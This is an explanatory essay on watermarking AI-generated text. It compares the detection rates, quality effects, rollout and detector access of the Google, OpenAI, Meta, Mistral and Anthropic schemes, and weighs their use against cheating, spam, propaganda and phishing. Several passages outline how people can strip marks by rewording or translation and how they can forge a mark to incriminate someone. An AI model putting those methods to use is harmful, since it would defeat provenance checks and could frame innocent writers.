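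Mistral, OpenAI and Meta each found their own watermark at least as good as the rivals they tested. Mistral found that its Keyrings detected more marked text than OpenAI's textGrain, Google's SynthID-Text and Meta's TextSeal2 when all four reduced the variety of answers by a comparable amount. OpenAI had found that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. Meta found TextSeal2 comparable to textGrain in ordinary generation and better with speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, replacing the first one it rejects.

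Detection in Meta's tests depended heavily on the conditions. Sander and colleagues had an open Qwen model answer everyday questions, then measured the share of 200-token answers that each detector flagged at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

In ordinary generation, the differences between the methods are within the margin of error. The methods differ more under speculative decoding because the replacement tokens, about a third of the text in these tests, can lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. Sander and colleagues raised textGrain's detection rate to 84% by using its own procedure for speculative decoding, but the model then produced 5% fewer tokens per round.

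textGrain also did better in Meta's test than in OpenAI's, with 89% against about 80% for texts of the same length, even though Meta allowed only a tenth as many false positives. The companies used different models and different kinds of text, and may have set different entropy budgets. Their headline percentages therefore can't rank the methods.

### SynthID-Text and the quality of marked answers

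SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, pairs them off, and decides each match using numbers computed from the key and the context. The winners advance to further rounds until one token is left.

A single match shows why this need not favour any word. Suppose the model gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%, and the software draws two candidates. Both are the likelier word 81% of the time. They differ 18% of the time, and then each word wins for half of all keys. The likelier word therefore comes out with probability

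0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90,

as it would without the watermark. Because the candidates come from fresh random draws, the same prompt can still lead to different answers.

Google tested the watermark's effect on quality with live traffic to its Gemini models. Gaskin (2026), in the Substack essay *Adjacent to Truth*, cites a paper in *Nature* that found equal user satisfaction with marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million responses. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make a chatbot noticeably worse for its users as a whole, but an average over millions of everyday requests could hide a loss in quality that only a few careful writers would notice.

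On benchmarks, OpenAI also found no practically meaningful drop in the performance of its Astra model with textGrain switched on, and Mistral found no significant difference with Keyrings. Benchmarks mostly measure whether a model completes a task correctly, so they too are a poor test of style.

### Ordinary editing and deliberate removal

The editing tests show how well detection works when people aren't trying to defeat it. Current detectors will usually find the mark if someone copies a few hundred tokens of ordinary prose and changes little, but textGrain's detector will usually miss it if they replace a quarter of the words throughout.

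An attacker can rewrite or translate the whole text instead of replacing a fixed share of words with random synonyms. OpenAI warns that both rewriting and translation can make its detector miss a watermark. Even a perfect score in a synonym test would not show how well a watermark survives changes chosen to remove it.

Zhang and colleagues showed that one general method could defeat three watermarks, but their tests used short news texts from a small model. When Harel-Canada and colleagues tried similar attacks in 2025, they removed the watermark only 26% of the time, and only 10% of the time once human reviewers had checked the quality of the results. These low rates are a serious objection to the idea that the random walk works reliably in practice, particularly because the original experiments relied on GPT-4 to judge quality.

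The experiments so far are weak evidence that watermarks are safe from removal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their general method may not be the most efficient attack on a particular watermark. Paraphrasing had mixed success in earlier studies because it often left parts of the text intact or made the writing worse. Better language models should reduce both problems, so success rates from 2023 or 2025 probably understate what an attacker could achieve with the models of late 2026.

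## Watermarks in use and the misuse they can detect

OpenAI knew early on that people could remove its watermark, and it marked no text until October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had debated the tool for about two years and that the tool had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," an insider told the newspaper, according to *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, OODA Loop's brief on the story.

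The developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the survey results from the same story. In April 2023 OpenAI commissioned a worldwide survey, in which people favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. In a second survey that month, of ChatGPT users, 69% believed that such a tool would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leadership worried mostly about losing customers this way.

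OpenAI gave other reasons in public. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company described its method as highly accurate, even against localised changes, but said that translation and rewording made the watermark "trivial to circumvention by bad actors". It also feared that a watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid, because others might take them for cheats even when they had used ChatGPT legitimately.

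### The EU rule and the rollouts

Google was the first company to deploy a text watermark. Aaronson notes that it put SynthID in all its Gemini text models, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced a free version that other developers can add to their models. Aaronson had hoped that California would require every company to use watermarks, but the state limited its requirement to audio and visual content. The United States still has no federal requirement, according to the think tank CEPA.

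The European Union went further with Article 50(2) of its AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. Providers had until 2 December to bring older models into line, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic and several other large providers, signed a code of practice on the rule in July. The code also covers organisations that use AI systems. Those that sign it commit to showing readers a visible icon, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media.

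The rule weakens the commercial case against watermarks. Willison argued in 2024 that a watermark put the company that added it at a competitive disadvantage and was ineffective, because a determined cheat could switch to an unmarked model. A company that sells in Europe now faces rivals with the same obligation, though a cheat can still switch to an unmarked model.

In August, Anthropic announced the watermark for Claude and said its approach originated in Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. Its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, from the recent Fable 5.2 back to Opus 3. On six of the older models, a developer who changes the temperature or either of two related settings may get text without a reliable mark.

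OpenAI followed on 5 October with a narrower plan, promising to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Rijo reports that developers who use its models through the API, the interface for other companies' software, can switch the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default. A month later TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that writes about the technology, still described the EU marking as "rolling out". Mistral published its Keyrings method on 2 December, the day the grace period for older models ended.

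| Company | Text that carries a mark | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Output of the Gemini text models | A restricted group |
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and some business customers |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU; API output if the developer opts in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

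### Who can run the detectors

Aaronson's academic colleagues have been "begging" for a way to check whether students are using AI to cheat. Google's restrictions made its watermark of little use to them. When Anthropic announced its own, Aaronson understood that anyone could run the detector. So far Anthropic has opened the detector only to organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. A university can apply, but Anthropic doesn't mention individual lecturers. In late November, Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still couldn't test for the mark.

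This may change. Anthropic plans to widen access, and the blogger Sean Goedecke thinks the EU code will eventually require companies to offer the service free to every EU citizen.

OpenAI assesses applications case by case. It has kept the text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" (quoted in Rijo), but anyone can use its checker for images and audio, introduced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The checker also looks for signed metadata, a label in the file that is easy to remove but can't be forged without the company's signing key.

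A public text detector would also help people who want to remove or forge the mark. The attack by Zhang and colleagues works without a detector, but an attacker who had one could stop editing as soon as it no longer found the mark. If the detector gave a score, a forger could reword an unmarked text repeatedly and keep each change that raised the score. A company could limit the damage by giving only yes-or-no answers and capping the number of checks.

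Even a lecturer with full access would have to check with several companies, because each company's detector can find only that company's watermark. Alex Selby pointed out in the comments under Aaronson's post that every extra test makes a positive result less significant. With four independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of them flags a student's own essay is 3.9%. To bring that back to 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.25%, and would then miss more watermarked essays.

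### What a mark proves

A mark shows only that a model probably processed the text at some point. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't distinguish an essay Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the author's, and there may be too little signal to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a student who writes an essay in Korean and has Claude translate it into English hands in a fully marked text. OpenAI worried about a similar case in 2024.

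The law exempts standard editing, such as grammar correction, but Anthropic marks everything the model writes, according to The Next Web (2026). The difference hardly matters for light corrections, but it matters more for a press release that someone drafted and Claude reworked. Some users fear that readers will see a mark and assume the AI did all the work, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. Xiang Li of the textGrain team told 樊 that a watermark is a lead for further checking and can't show how much of a text is AI-generated.

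The weight a flag deserves as a lead depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 50 of them copied straight from a watermarked model, with a detector that performs as OpenAI's did on 400-token passages. It catches 46 of the 50 and wrongly flags 9 or 10 of the other 950, so about one flag in six is false. If the 50 students who cheated replace a quarter of their words with synonyms, the detector catches only 8 or 9 of them, and more than half of the flags are false. Full-length essays would give the detector more text to analyze, and a stricter threshold would reduce false flags but miss more cheating.

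Someone can also produce a mark deliberately to incriminate another person. The simplest way, which needs no key, is to have Claude paraphrase the victim's essay and then circulate the paraphrase as the original. A forger could also exploit the mark's robustness by changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a chatbot's medical advice. The altered advice would still carry the company's mark, because in Aaronson's scheme changing one word would lower a 200-token passage's score only from 300 to about 297. Signed metadata doesn't have this weakness, because any change to the signed content invalidates the signature.

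Failure to detect a watermark does not prove that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected, or it may come from a model that has no watermark.

### Models without a watermark

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose files are free to download, controls the software that draws the tokens and can leave the watermark out, but some will want to include it. Mahesh Balan, another of Aaronson's commenters, reports that vLLM, a popular program for running such models, now offers a version of Aaronson's sampling rule as an option. Balan's colleagues at Claremont Graduate University plan to use it to confirm that students' work came from the laboratory's own model, to which they have added safeguards, and not from another AI.

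People who want to avoid a watermark can still use the best models. Selby observes that they can have a weaker, local model reword a leading model's text, and that there will be too many local models for any authority to control. Such models already run on ordinary computers. In November 2026, Willison wrote about using Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka objects that rewording could make the text worse, because a person who can't see which words carry the mark has to change many of them. That would matter much less to a spammer than to a careful writer.

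### Student cheating

Students have a clear motive to remove the watermark and can do so in a minute, but many won't bother, because a student who uses a chatbot to avoid writing an essay may not want to reword its output either. A watermark could work well on these students' essays. A teacher who gets a positive result can ask to see drafts or discuss the essay's argument with the student before accusing anyone.

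By default, ChatGPT watermarks text only in the EU, so a watermark detector can't catch a student in Texas who pastes in its answer unchanged. Claude or Gemini would give the same student watermarked text, but a classmate could tell the student to use ChatGPT instead.

Programming homework is harder to check. Aaronson expects most code to have enough entropy for a watermark, since programmers can choose variable names and spacing, or write b+a instead of a+b. A commenter replied that automatic formatting tools standardise the spacing and that models tend to copy the conventions of existing code. Anthropic also expects code to carry less of a mark than most prose.

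### Spam and fake reviews

A spammer has little reason to remove a watermark until websites start looking for it. Even if they do, short posts are hard to detect individually. Under Aaronson's scheme, a 50-token review in which half the tokens are forced and half are even choices between two words would score, on average, only 1.8 standard deviations above human text, which is too little to act on. The combined score of twenty such reviews from one account would average nearly 8 standard deviations above that of human text, so a site that pooled each account's posts could identify a careless spammer with confidence.

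But spammers who work in bulk are likely to use an API or an open model. OpenAI's API output has no watermark unless the customer asks for one, which a spammer won't do. Claude's API output is marked, but review sites and social networks are not among the examples Anthropic gives of organisations that may use its detector. A watermark can currently expose a fake review only if the review came from one of a few models and was posted on a site with special access to a detector.

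### Propaganda and phishing

A state-backed propaganda team has a strong motive to hide its methods and the staff to run its own model, so a watermark will mostly catch amateurish or rushed campaigns. Those are still worth catching, and restricted access is less of a problem here because journalists, fact-checkers and police are among the groups that can apply to use Claude's detector. Investigators could also pool hundreds of posts that they suspect come from the same campaign.

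A match would identify the model but not the customer. Anthropic has promised that its mark contains nothing about the user. One of Aaronson's commenters asked whether changing the key could reveal when a model wrote a text, and Aaronson agreed that a mark could hold a few extra bits, such as the model's name or the time. Another commenter predicted that companies would eventually add user IDs, which would make both propagandists and all other users easier to trace.

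Watermarks are poorly suited to catching phishing because the messages are often short, the victim has no detector, and the damage may be done within minutes. An email filter with access to the detector could detect that a machine wrote a message, but that is no longer suspicious in itself, since honest businesses also use chatbots to write their emails. Danylo Yakymenko, also commenting on Aaronson's post, concluded that watermarks don't stop "any real criminals" because removing them is so easy, which seems right for phishing.

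### Machine text in training data

AI companies may want to keep machine-written text out of the material on which they train new models. Almost nobody is trying to defeat a detector used for this purpose. A blogger who publishes Claude's output has no reason to care whether Anthropic later filters it out, and Anthropic already holds the key. Errors also do little harm, because nobody is accused of anything and a filter that wrongly discards 1% of human writing leaves the other 99%.

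The filter would still miss text from before the company adopted watermarks, text from open models, and anything that people have since rewritten. To find other companies' output, the company would also need access to their detectors. But it can remove part of its own output without anyone else's cooperation, which makes filtering training data the easiest of these uses to defend.

### Detectors that need no key

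Most teachers can't test for a watermark, so Aaronson mainly sends colleagues to Pangram, a commercial detector, as "a first line of defense". Pangram looks for habits of style instead of a watermark, so it can be used on text from any company's model. Anthropic's examples of such habits are the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly". The newsletter platform Substack has built Pangram into its service.

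One commenter quotes an account of Pangram that complicates Aaronson's prediction that such detectors would get worse. According to that account, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned only to imitate human text, were the hardest to detect. Later models learned to prefer some kinds of answer over others, and Pangram detects those preferences. So a model can become both more capable and easier to recognise, at least while its makers don't change its style.

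Style-based detection can wrongly flag a person who writes in a similar style. Another commenter ran a children's book his wife wrote through Pangram, which attributed all of the first chapter and a quarter to a half of many others to AI. One anecdote can't establish how often this happens, but it shows the kind of result an accused writer may have to dispute. Pangram lacks a keyed watermark's built-in limit on false flags, so its error rate has to be measured by testing and may vary with the kind of writing. The two methods fail for different reasons, so a flag from both is stronger evidence than a flag from only one, though neither method can rule out that a person wrote a draft and a model translated it.

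### Is a removable mark worth having?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Aaronson both think watermarks are worth using even though they are easy to remove. They argue that a watermark doesn't lower the quality of the text, and that many people won't make even a small effort to remove it. This argument is strong for student essays and for training data. But Mowshowitz's outline of the scheme includes a service that lets anyone check a text, and none of the three big companies offers one. Until they do, most people who leave the watermark in will go uncaught because nobody can check for it.

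Critics reply that the watermark misses the people who do the most harm and may give everyone else false confidence. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* criticises press coverage of Claude's watermark for presenting it as a broader advance in transparency than it is. Readers may start to treat unmarked text as human. Suppose models write half of the posts on a website and the detector recognises a fifth of those. Of the posts it doesn't flag, 44% are still machine-written, compared with 50% before the check. Labelling those posts "no AI detected" would be accurate but would mislead readers.
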